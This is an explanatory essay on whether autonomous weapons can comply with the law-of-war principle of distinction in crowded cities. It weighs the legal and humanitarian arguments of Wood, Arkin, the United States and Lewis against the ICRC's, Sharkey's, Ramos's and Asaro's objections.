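# Autonomous weapons and the principle of distinction in dense urban combat

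## What the law of distinction protects and what an autonomous weapon is

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. Distinction is a rule of the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. It requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only combatants and military objects. Armies and navies have used simple autonomous weapons for decades. With the large exception of mines, they have mostly used them against missiles, radars and warships, in places with few civilians. Militaries are now widening the range of targets and settings, and governments and lawyers disagree about whether such weapons can comply with the rule of distinction in a crowded city.

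On one street, a soldier in uniform is firing a machine gun from a third-floor window of an apartment block. Below, a woman is carrying water home. On a balcony across the road, a man in jeans is talking into a phone and looking toward the troops the gunner is shooting at. The gunner is a lawful target. The woman is a civilian, and nobody may attack her. An observer cannot tell from the man's clothes, phone and posture whether he is telling a mortar crew where its shells are landing, which would make him a lawful target for as long as he does it, or telling his brother which road is safe.

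### The rules of Additional Protocol I

Most of the modern rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that added to the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 48, the basic rule, requires each party to tell civilians apart from combatants, and civilian objects apart from military objectives, throughout a conflict. Each party may direct its operations only against the combatants and the military objectives.

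Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians. A civilian loses that protection only by taking a direct part in hostilities, and only for as long as the participation lasts. Whether an act counts as direct participation can depend on the civilian's purpose, which a camera cannot record. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A civilian who does so for personal gain stays protected, but one who does so to help the enemy is taking a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers may attack that person during the theft.

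The same article bans indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one, or cannot limit the weapon's effects as the law requires. Shelling a whole block because there is a gunner somewhere inside it would clearly be indiscriminate. The article also forbids bombardment that treats several separate military objectives in a town as a single one, so an attacker who finds a gunner and a mortar crew three streets apart may not treat the streets between them as part of the target.

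Under Article 50, a civilian is, roughly, anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to the militias and other groups that fight with them. If there is doubt about a person, the attacker must treat that person as a civilian. A civilian population remains civilian even when fighters mingle with it.

Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralization must offer a definite military advantage at the time. A tank or a military radar qualifies by nature. Other objects qualify only temporarily, such as the ICRC's examples of a hill, a hotel that houses troops and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) adds a civilian bus that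 carries soldiers and then goes back to carrying passengers. The gunner's flat is a military objective by use while the gunner fires from it, and may stop being one soon after the gunner leaves. If there is doubt about a house, a school or a place of worship, the attacker must presume that it is serving its ordinary purpose.

Article 41 protects people who are hors de combat ("out of the fight"). It covers anyone who is in enemy hands, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or has been left unconscious or helpless by wounds or sickness, provided that they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. A gunner who is shot and slumps unconscious beside the weapon goes from lawful target to protected person in a second or two. No treaty fixes a single sign of surrender, and states read even the white flag differently. The ICRC lists Belgium and France among the states that read it as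 surrender, and the United States and Canada among those that read it as a wish to talk.

Article 57 sets out the precautions an attacker must take before and during an attack. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians and do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimize civilian harm, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, and a patrol under fire can verify much less than a staff planning a strike for next week.

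Additional Protocol I binds only the states that join it. According to the reference article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. The protocol also mainly covers wars between states, while much urban fighting is between a state and an armed group. In both situations, customary law still applies. It consists of rules that states generally follow out of a sense of legal duty, and it binds even states that have not signed a treaty.

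Most of the protocol's core is customary law. The ICRC's study of customary law includes the rule of distinction, the protection of civilians who take no direct part in hostilities, the definition of a military objective, the ban on indiscriminate attacks and the protection of people who are hors de combat. The Exeter law professor Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the duty to verify targets is also customary. The United States has criticized the ICRC study's method but accepts that it is bound by the rule of distinction.

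The presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt has a weaker legal basis. ICRC lawyers describe the rule for doubtful cases as an assessment of whether there are sufficient indicators to warrant an attack, and they attribute the presumption to Additional Protocol I. A state outside the treaty may therefore have to assess a person's status carefully without having to presume that the person is a civilian. How sure an attacker must be is a separate dispute.

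### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Suppose the attacker hits the gunner's window and falling masonry kills the woman below. The attacker directed the strike at a lawful target, so the strike did not breach distinction. The rules on proportionality and precautions govern her death, which is incidental harm. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rules on precautions cover questions such as whether the attacker could have waited half a minute for her to pass or used a smaller munition. If the attacker complied with these rules, her death may be lawful.

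Now suppose the attacker shoots the man on the balcony, mistaking him for an enemy spotter when he was talking to his brother. Taking a civilian for a lawful target is misidentification. It is a failure of distinction in the ordinary sense of the word, but whether an honest error of this kind breaks the law depends on how much certainty the law required beforehand. The two deaths may look the same in a casualty count, but they have different causes. Better target recognition would have saved the man, but it could have helped the woman only if somebody, or something, was also watching the pavement. An attacker can also breach distinction without hurting anyone, by deliberately destroying an empty school that has no military use.

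Article 51 of the protocol blurs the boundary between distinction and proportionality a little, because it lists disproportionate attacks as one kind of indiscriminate attack. In practice, though, the tests come in sequence. Sari points out that proportionality applies only to attacks on military objectives, so an attacker must verify the target before weighing the harm.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

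An autonomous weapon is usually defined by two "critical functions", selecting a target and applying force to it. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2023, counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The ICRC uses nearly the same definition and describes how such a weapon works. After a person activates it, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight or a radio signal. The weapon compares the readings with a target profile, a generalized pattern representing the intended type of target, and strikes if they match. The person who activated it has chosen a pattern, an area and a period, but does not know exactly which object will trigger the strike, or when.

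*What are LAWS?* (lethal autonomous weapon systems), from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, notes that autonomous weapons do not need artificial intelligence. An anti-personnel mine is an autonomous weapon whose target profile is a footstep. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. It searches, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks the result without operator input during the engagement. Loitering munitions are flying warheads that circle over an area until a target appears. Some rely on an operator to find the target and are not autonomous in this sense. Others find it with their own sensors, such as Israel's Harpy, which homes on radar emissions.

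Several weapons and tools that people often call autonomous fall outside the definition. The operator of a remotely piloted drone watches the gunner's window on a screen, decides that the person there is a combatant and fires, so the drone is not autonomous, however far away the operator is. With lock-on guidance, the missile steers itself to the window, but only after an operator has marked it as the target. The US directive calls such weapons semi-autonomous, and also applies the term to weapons that engage "specific target groups" of an operator's choosing. Decision-support software analyses video and intercepted signals and reports that the window is probably a firing position, but an officer decides whether to order the strike. A munition is autonomous if a commander launches it to circle the district for twenty minutes and strike any person whose outline matches that of someone holding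 a long weapon. It may strike the gunner, or a civilian with a similar outline, such as a plumber carrying a length of pipe.

A rifleman can judge the target just before the shot, but whoever activates an autonomous weapon must judge in advance, and lawyers disagree about whether that can be enough. In the ICRC's view, the user must be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any time in its period of operation, would be lawful. Sari argues that nobody can finish verifying a target before it has been singled out, so part of the duty remains until the weapon has found a particular person or object. On that reading, a person or the machine itself must still do some verification after launch. The ICRC holds that people cannot delegate legal judgments to a machine.

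States still disagree on how to define an autonomous weapon. They have met since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, and since 2017 in a formal Group of Governmental Experts that adopts its reports by consensus. The wording has changed repeatedly. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that in November 2024 the experts provisionally settled on systems that can "identify and/or select" a target and engage it. By the following winter, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) required a system to identify, select and engage a target. That draft also made clear that a weapon still counts as autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. Without such a clause, a state could argue that almost no weapon qualifies, since a person nearly always describes the kind of target in advance.

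On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report with a new characterization of a lethal autonomous weapon system: one or more weapons and other technology "operating together" and, as a combination, "capable" of identifying, selecting and striking a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without a human operator stepping in. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which excluded, for instance, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery able to fire without it. The group's chair maintained that "operating together" means the same. Sari doubts this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), and thinks that "capable" may cover parts of a sensor network merely because they could supply data to an autonomous weapon. States might then have to put those parts through the legal review that Additional Protocol I prescribes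 for new weapons.

The philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, have a different objection to the phrase about loss of life. They call the text far too broad, because a system that attacks only objects can also kill people, for example when debris falls on inhabited areas. They also object to narrow definitions. In 2017 the British defense ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and said that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and no plans to develop any. The ministry has since softened that wording. A ban that used the old British definition would have covered almost no weapons in service, while one that used the American definition would cover mines and the Phalanx.

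The argument will return if states open treaty talks, which they have yet to do. The legal news service Jurist reported in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) that American and Russian opposition had blocked a mandate that November. Existing law still applies, and UN General Assembly resolution 80/57 reaffirmed that no one may use a weapon, autonomous or otherwise, that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law.

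### What makes dense cities hard

A megacity is an urban area of more than ten million people. Delhi, Karachi and Istanbul are megacities in states that have not ratified Additional Protocol I. Mosul and Gaza City, which saw some of the heaviest urban fighting of recent years, are far smaller, so applying lessons from those battles to megacities requires extrapolation. The protocol's rules are the same for a megacity as for a village, but an attacker must apply them to different facts.

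In dense urban combat, fighters and civilians share the same streets, and the fighters are usually a small minority. Militaries have made most existing autonomous weapons tolerable by using them where there are no civilians or by putting up barriers to keep civilians out, but these safeguards are not available in an inhabited district.

In cities, fighters and civilians can also be on different floors of the same building. The gunner may be on the third floor, with families on the second and fourth, a shop at street level and people sheltering in the basement. They all share the same map coordinates. Lawyers disagree about whether the gunner's presence makes only the flat or the whole block a military objective, and the answer determines whether damage to the neighbors' homes counts as incidental harm.

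An attacker also cannot empty the district by warning people to leave. Some are too old or ill to move, some have no transport or nowhere to sleep, and some find the road closed by one army or the other. Civilians who stay do not lose that status. An attacker who programs a weapon on the assumption that everyone left is an enemy abandons the presumption in Article 50.

Fighters in cities often wear ordinary clothes and hide their weapons until they use them, while police officers, shop guards and frightened residents may carry guns and take no part in the war. Without uniforms to go by, an attacker has to rely on conduct. A force that hides its fighters among civilians may be breaking the law, but under Article 51 the attacker still has all its duties toward those civilians.

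## The case that autonomous weapons can comply and could spare civilians

Defenders of autonomous weapons accept that it is hard to tell fighters from civilians in a crowded city, but reply that soldiers find it hard too. Their legal claim is that distinction governs attacks, not weapons, so the lawfulness of an autonomous weapon depends on where and how a commander uses it. Their humanitarian claim is that machines could make fewer fatal mistakes than soldiers and do less damage around the target. Either claim could be true without the other. A weapon that is lawful against tanks in a desert may do nothing for civilians in a city, and saving lives there would not by itself make a weapon lawful.

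### Distinction as a rule for attacks

Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics and laws of war at the Hamburg University of Technology, sets out the legal claim in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), an article in the Texas National Security Review. The critics he answers argue that software cannot make the judgments that distinction demands, so any use of an autonomous weapon is indiscriminate. Wood points out that rifles, grenades and bombs make no judgments, and that the law puts the duty to distinguish on the people who use them. The lawyer Michael Schmitt made a similar argument in 2012, and the United States told the UN talks in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) that the law of war was a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons.

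On this view, a technical weakness limits the missions for which a commander may lawfully choose the weapon. If a munition sometimes confuses armored vehicles with excavators, a commander may be able to use it on open steppe but not beside a building site. Wood likewise argues that a less predictable system has fewer lawful uses. Wood accepts that Article 51 also bans weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, but argues that no such blanket ban covers existing or near-future autonomous weapons.

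The argument assumes that the commander knows what the weapon does reliably, what it does badly and which civilians it is likely to encounter. A naval officer can often say which civilians are likely to be on a stretch of open sea, but an officer planning an attack on an apartment district can seldom do so street by street.

Wood also argues that a weapon cannot itself carry out an attack. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence, and in Wood's view an act needs an agent, while a weapon only executes a process, much as a shell follows its trajectory. The law therefore judges the person who decides to launch. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Sari's view that part of the duty to verify targets continues after launch.

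### From tanks to fighters without uniforms

Wood argues that when two armies are trying to destroy each other's equipment, telling lawful from unlawful targets is mostly object recognition. The Harpy and the Phalanx already work this way, as do munitions that find armored vehicles by radar, and the vast majority of autonomous weapons in use or development attack objects. A munition that detects tanks by sound or ground vibration may mistakenly strike a bulldozer or a tractor. Wood holds that an attack may be lawful despite this risk if destroying the tanks matters enough, no more discriminating weapon is available and the expected civilian harm is not excessive.

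This part of the case is the strongest because it describes weapons that militaries already have, but it covers only some targets in a city. A tank's shape and engine noise identify it, while a gunner's flat may look the same from outside as the flats on either side.

For weapons used against people, Wood starts with wars in which both sides wear uniforms. The weapon must match clothing to an enemy uniform about as well as a soldier could in the same situation, a standard for which Wood cites Heller (2023). Wood says that machines can already do this, citing a 2016 think-tank report and a 2020 law journal article. Horowitz (2016) wrote that robots able to tell a person holding a rifle from one holding a stick still seemed to be "on the horizon". Recognition software has improved greatly since then, but the imaginary drone in one of Wood's examples recognizes combat dress with high reliability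 and weapons with only medium reliability, and it mistakes mops for rifles. Where fighters wear ordinary clothes, an autonomous system would have to rely on recognizing weapons, the less reliable of the two skills.

Critics also say respecting surrender requires reading a person's intentions. Wood replies that Article 41 protects someone who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so the attacker need not guess at unexpressed intentions. Soldiers can do this by laying down their arms and raising their hands, showing a white flag or calling out. Wood says machines can reliably recognize such patterns and some existing platforms already do. Raised hands are probably the easiest signal for a machine. A white flag is harder because states disagree about its meaning, and a spoken surrender requires a microphone close enough to pick it up.

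Wood's argument about the wounded relies on how the law judges mistakes. Article 41 protects people whom an attacker should recognize as hors de combat. Under the Rendulic rule, from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, a court judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. An infantryman clearing a trench may be able to see and hear that an enemy is helpless. A pilot strafing the same trench usually cannot, and the law does not require the pilot to. The standard for someone using an autonomous weapon would depend on the weapon's sensors and distance from the fighting. By itself, this reasoning could reward an attacker for sending a machine with poor sensors. Wood answers that those limits also restrict where a commander may send it, and that better optics and image recognition will improve its judgments, though some of that improvement is still to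 come.

In the hardest case, which is also the most typical in cities, fighters wear no uniform and civilians may carry the same guns. Wood concedes that telling them apart while nobody is fighting will probably be practically impossible for a machine, as it will be for a soldier. In Wood's view, both should hold fire until a person takes a direct part in hostilities, especially through violence. The machine would have to determine whether a person is armed and whether they are using their weapon in a way that makes them a lawful target, such as aiming it at friendly troops. Wood thinks object recognition can largely answer both questions.

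On the street described earlier, this rule would allow a strike on the gunner in the window and protect the woman carrying water. It would also protect the man on the balcony, whether he was directing mortar fire or talking to his brother. Wood acknowledges that lookouts, people who call in mortar strikes by phone, porters who supply fighters and people who lay roadside bombs may be taking a direct part in ways that are hard to detect. A cautious program would treat them as civilians until it had conclusive evidence.

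The proposal works only if the weapon can tell a fighter aiming at soldiers from a shop guard aiming at a looter in the few seconds either is visible. Commanders must also be willing to field a weapon that does not attack enemy spotters. Wood describes no weapon that has fought this way, so this part of the case is a claim about what machines could do.

Wood goes further and argues that the law may sometimes oblige a commander to use an autonomous weapon, because Article 57 requires attackers to choose means that minimize civilian harm. Wood's example is an enemy command center in a city, where a drone expected to shoot a few civilians by mistake would still kill fewer than a bomb. Whether the law excuses mistakes the commander foresaw is a separate dispute. The duty would arise only if the weapon did less civilian harm than the alternatives.

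### Arkin's case for better conduct

The roboticist Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology argued that future machines would do less harm than soldiers. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he expects them to behave better, though not perfectly, so his argument depends on how soldiers behave.

Arkin's main evidence is a survey from Iraq. Between August and October 2006, an Army mental health team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, and for the first time it asked about battlefield ethics. About 10 percent reported mistreating noncombatants, which meant damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it was not necessary. Seventeen percent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade's life or to obtain important information about insurgents. Soldiers and Marines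 differed on several other questions that Arkin lists:

| Survey answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

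The survey supports Arkin's view that emotion and stress matter. Harben (2007) reported for the Army in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* that troops with high levels of anger or heavy combat experience were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels. But the mistreatment consisted of hitting noncombatants and damaging property, so the figures do not show how often troops shot civilians, in anger or by mistake. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that troops with hostile thoughts had not acted on them, which is hard to reconcile with the 10 percent who admitted mistreatment.

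Arkin also cites a 1975 study of Vietnam veterans, which found that all the men who had been in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8 percent of those in light combat had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. These figures combine witnesses with perpetrators, so they show that atrocities were common knowledge among combat troops but not how many men took part.

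Arkin gives several reasons to expect robots to do better than soldiers, and the one about risk applies most directly to cities. A soldier who glimpses someone in a doorway holding what may be a rifle might shoot because waiting could be fatal. A robot does not have to protect itself, and its commander can accept losing it, so it can wait for a clearer view or move closer. This benefit depends on commanders programming the robot to wait, and it shrinks when the person in the doorway may be about to shoot at friendly soldiers beside the robot.

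Autonomous weapons, present or future, also feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge. This removes only the errors that emotion causes, and a machine can still mistake a farm tool for a rifle. Arkin hopes that robots will also avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. He cites it as a likely factor in the 1988 shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes, an American warship. A robot would have this advantage only if its designers and users did not build in a false assumption.

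Other parts of the argument depend on technology that was still to come in 2010. Arkin expected robots to have better sensors than people, including radar that sees through walls, and to combine information from many sources faster than a person could. Better sensors would help with distinction only if they could detect the facts that make someone a lawful target.

Arkin also suggests that a robot working alongside soldiers could record everyone's conduct and report violations, and that its presence alone might discourage them. That could be a real gain, since many troops would not commit to reporting a comrade, but an unarmed camera could provide it too.

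Arkin wrote that it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed. The unsolved problems included recognizing who is a combatant, translating the laws of war into rules that a machine can apply in real time, and assigning responsibility clearly. Arkin disclosed in another essay that the US Army Research Office funded part of the research. In *The Case for Banning Killer Robots*, he said he did not favor lethal weapons of any sort, but called the current level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable".

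The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) that it made little sense to ban weapons based on what technology could do at the time, since technology might improve. This is a good argument against a permanent ban based only on present shortcomings, but it does not help a commander decide today whether to launch a particular weapon into a particular street.

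### The American argument at the UN talks

The United States based its humanitarian argument largely on existing practice. *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), its working paper for the UN expert group, described five ways autonomy could protect civilians. For example, munitions can destroy or disable themselves if they have not served their purpose in time. Software can search hours of surveillance video and help commanders notice civilians, and it can estimate the likely damage from a strike in minutes instead of hours or days.

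More accurate weapons can carry smaller warheads. The paper mentions a missile under development that would deliver a ten-pound warhead within a meter of its target. A warhead that small might break the gunner's window frame without bringing the wall down on the woman walking below.

Machines can also reduce the need to shoot immediately in self-defense. Robots can scout ahead of a patrol, microphones can locate the source of gunfire in less than a second, and a land-based version of the Phalanx can shoot down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Troops then have more time to decide how to respond. The land-based Phalanx is an autonomous weapon, but it targets projectiles. The surveillance and damage-estimate software helps people make decisions, and the smaller warheads help even when a person chooses the target. These examples make a good case for precision and computing in war, but they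 provide little evidence that a machine would choose human targets in a city better than a soldier.

In its 2020 statement to the *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, the United States argued that using the opportunities could matter as much as reducing the risks.

Larry Lewis supported the argument with data from American operations. Lewis founded the center for autonomy and artificial intelligence at CNA, a nonprofit research organization that works for the US military, and served on the US delegation to the UN talks, according to CNA's profile. In a CNA paper (2018), Lewis reported that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. Having a person decide when to fire therefore doesn't guarantee a correct decision. Lewis proposed comparing how often autonomous and other weapons strike people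 by mistake. If autonomous weapons had the lower rate, using them might count as a feasible precaution under Article 57, which is close to Wood's conclusion.

The same paper gives reasons for caution. In one study of Afghanistan, drones caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft, despite their high-resolution cameras and precise weapons. Lewis attributed the difference to the wider targeting process, including a complicated chain of command and poor information sharing. The same faults could lead an autonomous weapon to harm civilians even if its recognition software were excellent.

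Lewis also warned that following the rules does not necessarily prevent harm. Brandon Schoettle and Michael Sivak of the University of Michigan found in 2015 that early self-driving cars were five times as likely to crash as conventional ones, although they were never at fault. The cars obeyed traffic rules but did not anticipate other drivers' mistakes. Lewis therefore wanted states to add practices that go beyond what the law requires, such as waiting longer and checking again for civilians nobody had noticed.

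Precision weapons do not protect civilians whom the attacker has mistaken for fighters, as Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) point out in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*. After synthesizing work on several thousand incidents, they suggested software that would warn operators when people enter the target area or when conditions have changed since planners estimated the damage. It could also warn operators that they have confused a civilian vehicle with the one they were tracking, or that they have missed a red cross or red crescent. Existing techniques could support these tools, and a person could still make every decision to strike. But Lewis and Ilachinski saw no militaries seeking to field capabilities for their value in reducing civilian harm. The humanitarian claim therefore depends on what militaries buy and how they set it up, as well as on what the technology can do.

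Lewis recommended starting autonomous weapons in easier settings, such as underwater operations and air defense, and learning from those before moving to harder ones. Lewis considered it one of the most difficult tasks to tell civilians from insurgents without uniforms in a city.

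## The case that they cannot comply against people in cities

Lewis would not use autonomous weapons against fighters without uniforms until the weapons have been proven on easier targets. Critics would never use them against such fighters. Some argue that nobody can find a strike lawful before knowing whom it will hit. Some argue that certain weapons behave too unpredictably for anyone to aim them, or that a person's status depends on intentions and circumstances that sensors do not pick up. Others object on moral grounds that a machine should not choose whom to kill, even if every strike met the rule of distinction.

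### The ICRC's chain of reasoning

The ICRC made the most careful legal version of this case in its October 2025 position paper. Its reasoning is clearest for a munition that spends twenty minutes searching a district for the outline of someone holding a long weapon. The officer who launches it does not know who will match that outline, or where or when, whereas a drone pilot who shoots the wrong man has looked at that man and chosen him.

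The ICRC holds that people must make the legal judgments about an attack, because states and armed groups can act only through human beings and Article 57 places several of its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In its view, software may do technical work, such as comparing a shape with a pattern, but a person must decide whether the target is lawful and whether the software's work is good enough to rely on. Wood agrees with the ICRC that whoever launches the weapon carries out the attack, but concludes that the machine needs no more judgment than a bomb does.

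An autonomous weapon needs no human intervention after activation, so the ICRC concludes that the user must make all judgments about an attack by then. It treats each strike as an attack that began when the user activated the weapon. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, but it can point to the 1996 protocol on mines, which applies several rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

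The user's judgment must then hold for every strike the weapon could make, allowing for any relevant change the user could reasonably foresee. Over open water there may be few possibilities to consider. On the gunner's street, twenty minutes is long enough for the gunner to collapse, a neighbor to carry the gun outside to get rid of it, and a police officer to run out of the next building with a rifle. The user would have to judge in advance that striking each of them would be lawful, and striking the unconscious gunner plainly would not be.

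The ICRC wants users to choose only types of target whose legal status will probably stay the same between activation and strike. People do not meet that condition, because their status can change within seconds and a profile written beforehand cannot list every sign that someone is protected. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations. This is a more guarded claim than saying that no such strike could ever be lawful.

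Large numbers of weapons would add to the risk. The law forbids denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC argues that if a force released a swarm that could not recognize the wounded, it could expect some of the weapons to strike people whom others had already disabled.

### Why people are harder than tanks

The ICRC is less strict about objects that are military by nature. A tank's military character changes little from hour to hour, and it does not look much like anything civilians own. A munition set to recognize an enemy submarine by its sonar signature, shape and course is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, but one set to recognize the utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over could easily strike the same kind of truck full of fleeing families.

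The trucks show that the ICRC's line does not simply separate people from things. Objects that are military only by use, location or purpose, such as the gunner's flat, raise much the same difficulty as people because their status also depends on facts that can change. In a city, the ICRC's reasoning leaves autonomous weapons few targets, such as armored vehicles, radars and incoming projectiles. The ICRC proposes writing this limit into a treaty, along with a ban on weapons that target people, a call it renewed in November (ICRC, 2026).

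There is a precedent for treating people and vehicles differently as targets: the 1997 treaty that bans mines designed to be set off by a person does not ban mines designed for vehicles. But a tank crew may be trying to surrender, and a munition that homes on the hull will not detect that. The tank's stable legal status makes the strike easier to justify in advance, but it does not show whether the crew is surrendering.

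### Where the chain might break

Sari holds that verification continues after launch, which contradicts the ICRC's claim that the user can finish judging at activation. Sari divides the duty to verify into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal character, and singling out the particular person or object. The last part can't be done until the weapon has found something.

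This objection could help either side. If the duty to verify continues after launch and only people may make legal assessments, nobody could lawfully use an unsupervised autonomous weapon, even against a radar, because no person would be there to complete the verification. The ICRC does not go that far. Laurent Gisel, one of its legal experts, told reporters that it was not asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Avoiding that result means accepting either that a person can verify some kinds of target well enough in advance or that a machine may do part of the verifying. Anyone who accepts the second option has to ask how well the machine verifies targets.

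Rapid changes in a person's status are also less decisive than they first seem. The target profile is fixed, but the weapon compares it with current sensor data just before striking, much later than the officer who launched it could have looked. A profile that required the person to be firing at that moment would no longer match once the gunner collapsed. Wood's rule of holding fire until someone uses a weapon takes advantage of this. The ICRC's argument therefore depends on the further claim that no profile can capture the signs that matter. For example, it suggests that a machine may be unable to distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender from one about to shoulder it. Better sensors and software could weaken that claim, but they would not affect the requirement that a person make the legal judgment.

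Older weapons raise a similar problem. An artillery shell can take half a minute to land, and the crew cannot call it back if a wounded man crawls into the target area. The ICRC replies that such problems do not arise to the same degree when the user picks a specific target, place and time. This is persuasive against a munition that searches a district for twenty minutes, but much less so against one that can search only a single window and must strike within ten seconds. The ICRC's argument is therefore strongest against weapons that search widely for a long time, which are also the ones that would do most to replace soldiers in a city.

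Whether a lawful judgment about "every possible strike" leaves room for a known rate of error is a separate question.

### Weapons that nobody can predict

The ICRC also argues that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its user cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do, because a commander could not direct it at a specific objective or limit its effects. The ICRC has in mind software that goes on learning after activation and swarms whose members interact in ways that nobody programmed. This argument applies whether the target is a tank or a person.

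Engineers can meet part of this objection by freezing the software before use and testing it thoroughly, so that part applies only to particular designs. It is harder to test a weapon for the place where it will be used. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing on software that supports human targeting decisions, warns that tests give only a partial picture of how AI systems fail, and that data from one conflict may be a poor guide to another. The briefing does not cover autonomous weapons, but its warning applies more strongly to them because no person reviews their output before a strike. A weapon that performed well in one city might encounter different clothes, buildings and habits in the next.

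### The judgment argument

Critics argue that even a well-tested weapon that examined each person at the last possible moment could not judge what it saw. The British roboticist Noel Sharkey was making this case by 2010, in *Saying "No!" to Lethal Autonomous Targeting*. He has also pointed out that Additional Protocol I defines civilians only by exclusion, which gives programmers no defining feature for a weapon to detect. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons would face "great, if not insurmountable, difficulties" in telling lawful from unlawful targets.

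*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) gives a soldier's version of the argument. Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, wrote it for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In August 2009 the platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers with high-power scopes reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire. They hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

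Ramos would let AI inform targeting decisions but not make them. Autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter. On a wartime street, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a figure at an upstairs window could be hanging laundry or preparing to fire. Ramos argues that soldiers infer intent, consider context and weigh social cues, while "AI computes; it does not judge". Ramos believes more data and computing power will not close that gap.

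The firefight is awkward evidence for this conclusion. Ramos had skilled observers and several sources that agreed, and he exercised judgment, but he still got it wrong. He accepts that software that flagged contradictions between the sources might have changed the outcome. The firefight therefore supports using machines as a check on soldiers at least as well as it supports keeping soldiers in charge.

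The most common reply, which Wood also gives, is that soldiers face the same ambiguity. But a soldier who has patrolled the district for a month may know that the man on the balcony stands there with his phone every evening. The soldier can also shout to him, or guess his purpose by imagining being in his place. Several of these advantages come from time and familiarity, which a pilot at several thousand meters also lacks, so autonomous weapons can compare differently with an infantry patrol than with a pilot carrying out an air strike.

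Better technology would therefore weaken some of the argument. Image recognition can get better at telling a broom from a rifle, and designers can give a machine some of the context that a patrol builds up. Neither a sensor nor a soldier can detect a purpose that has no outward sign.

In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro argues that distinction, proportionality and military necessity implicitly require human judgment, so nobody may let a machine start using lethal force unless a person has decided that it is legitimate in that individual case. On this reading, a machine that was right more often than any soldier would still be unlawful. The weak point is that Asaro infers this requirement from rules written for people, at a time when only people could apply them.

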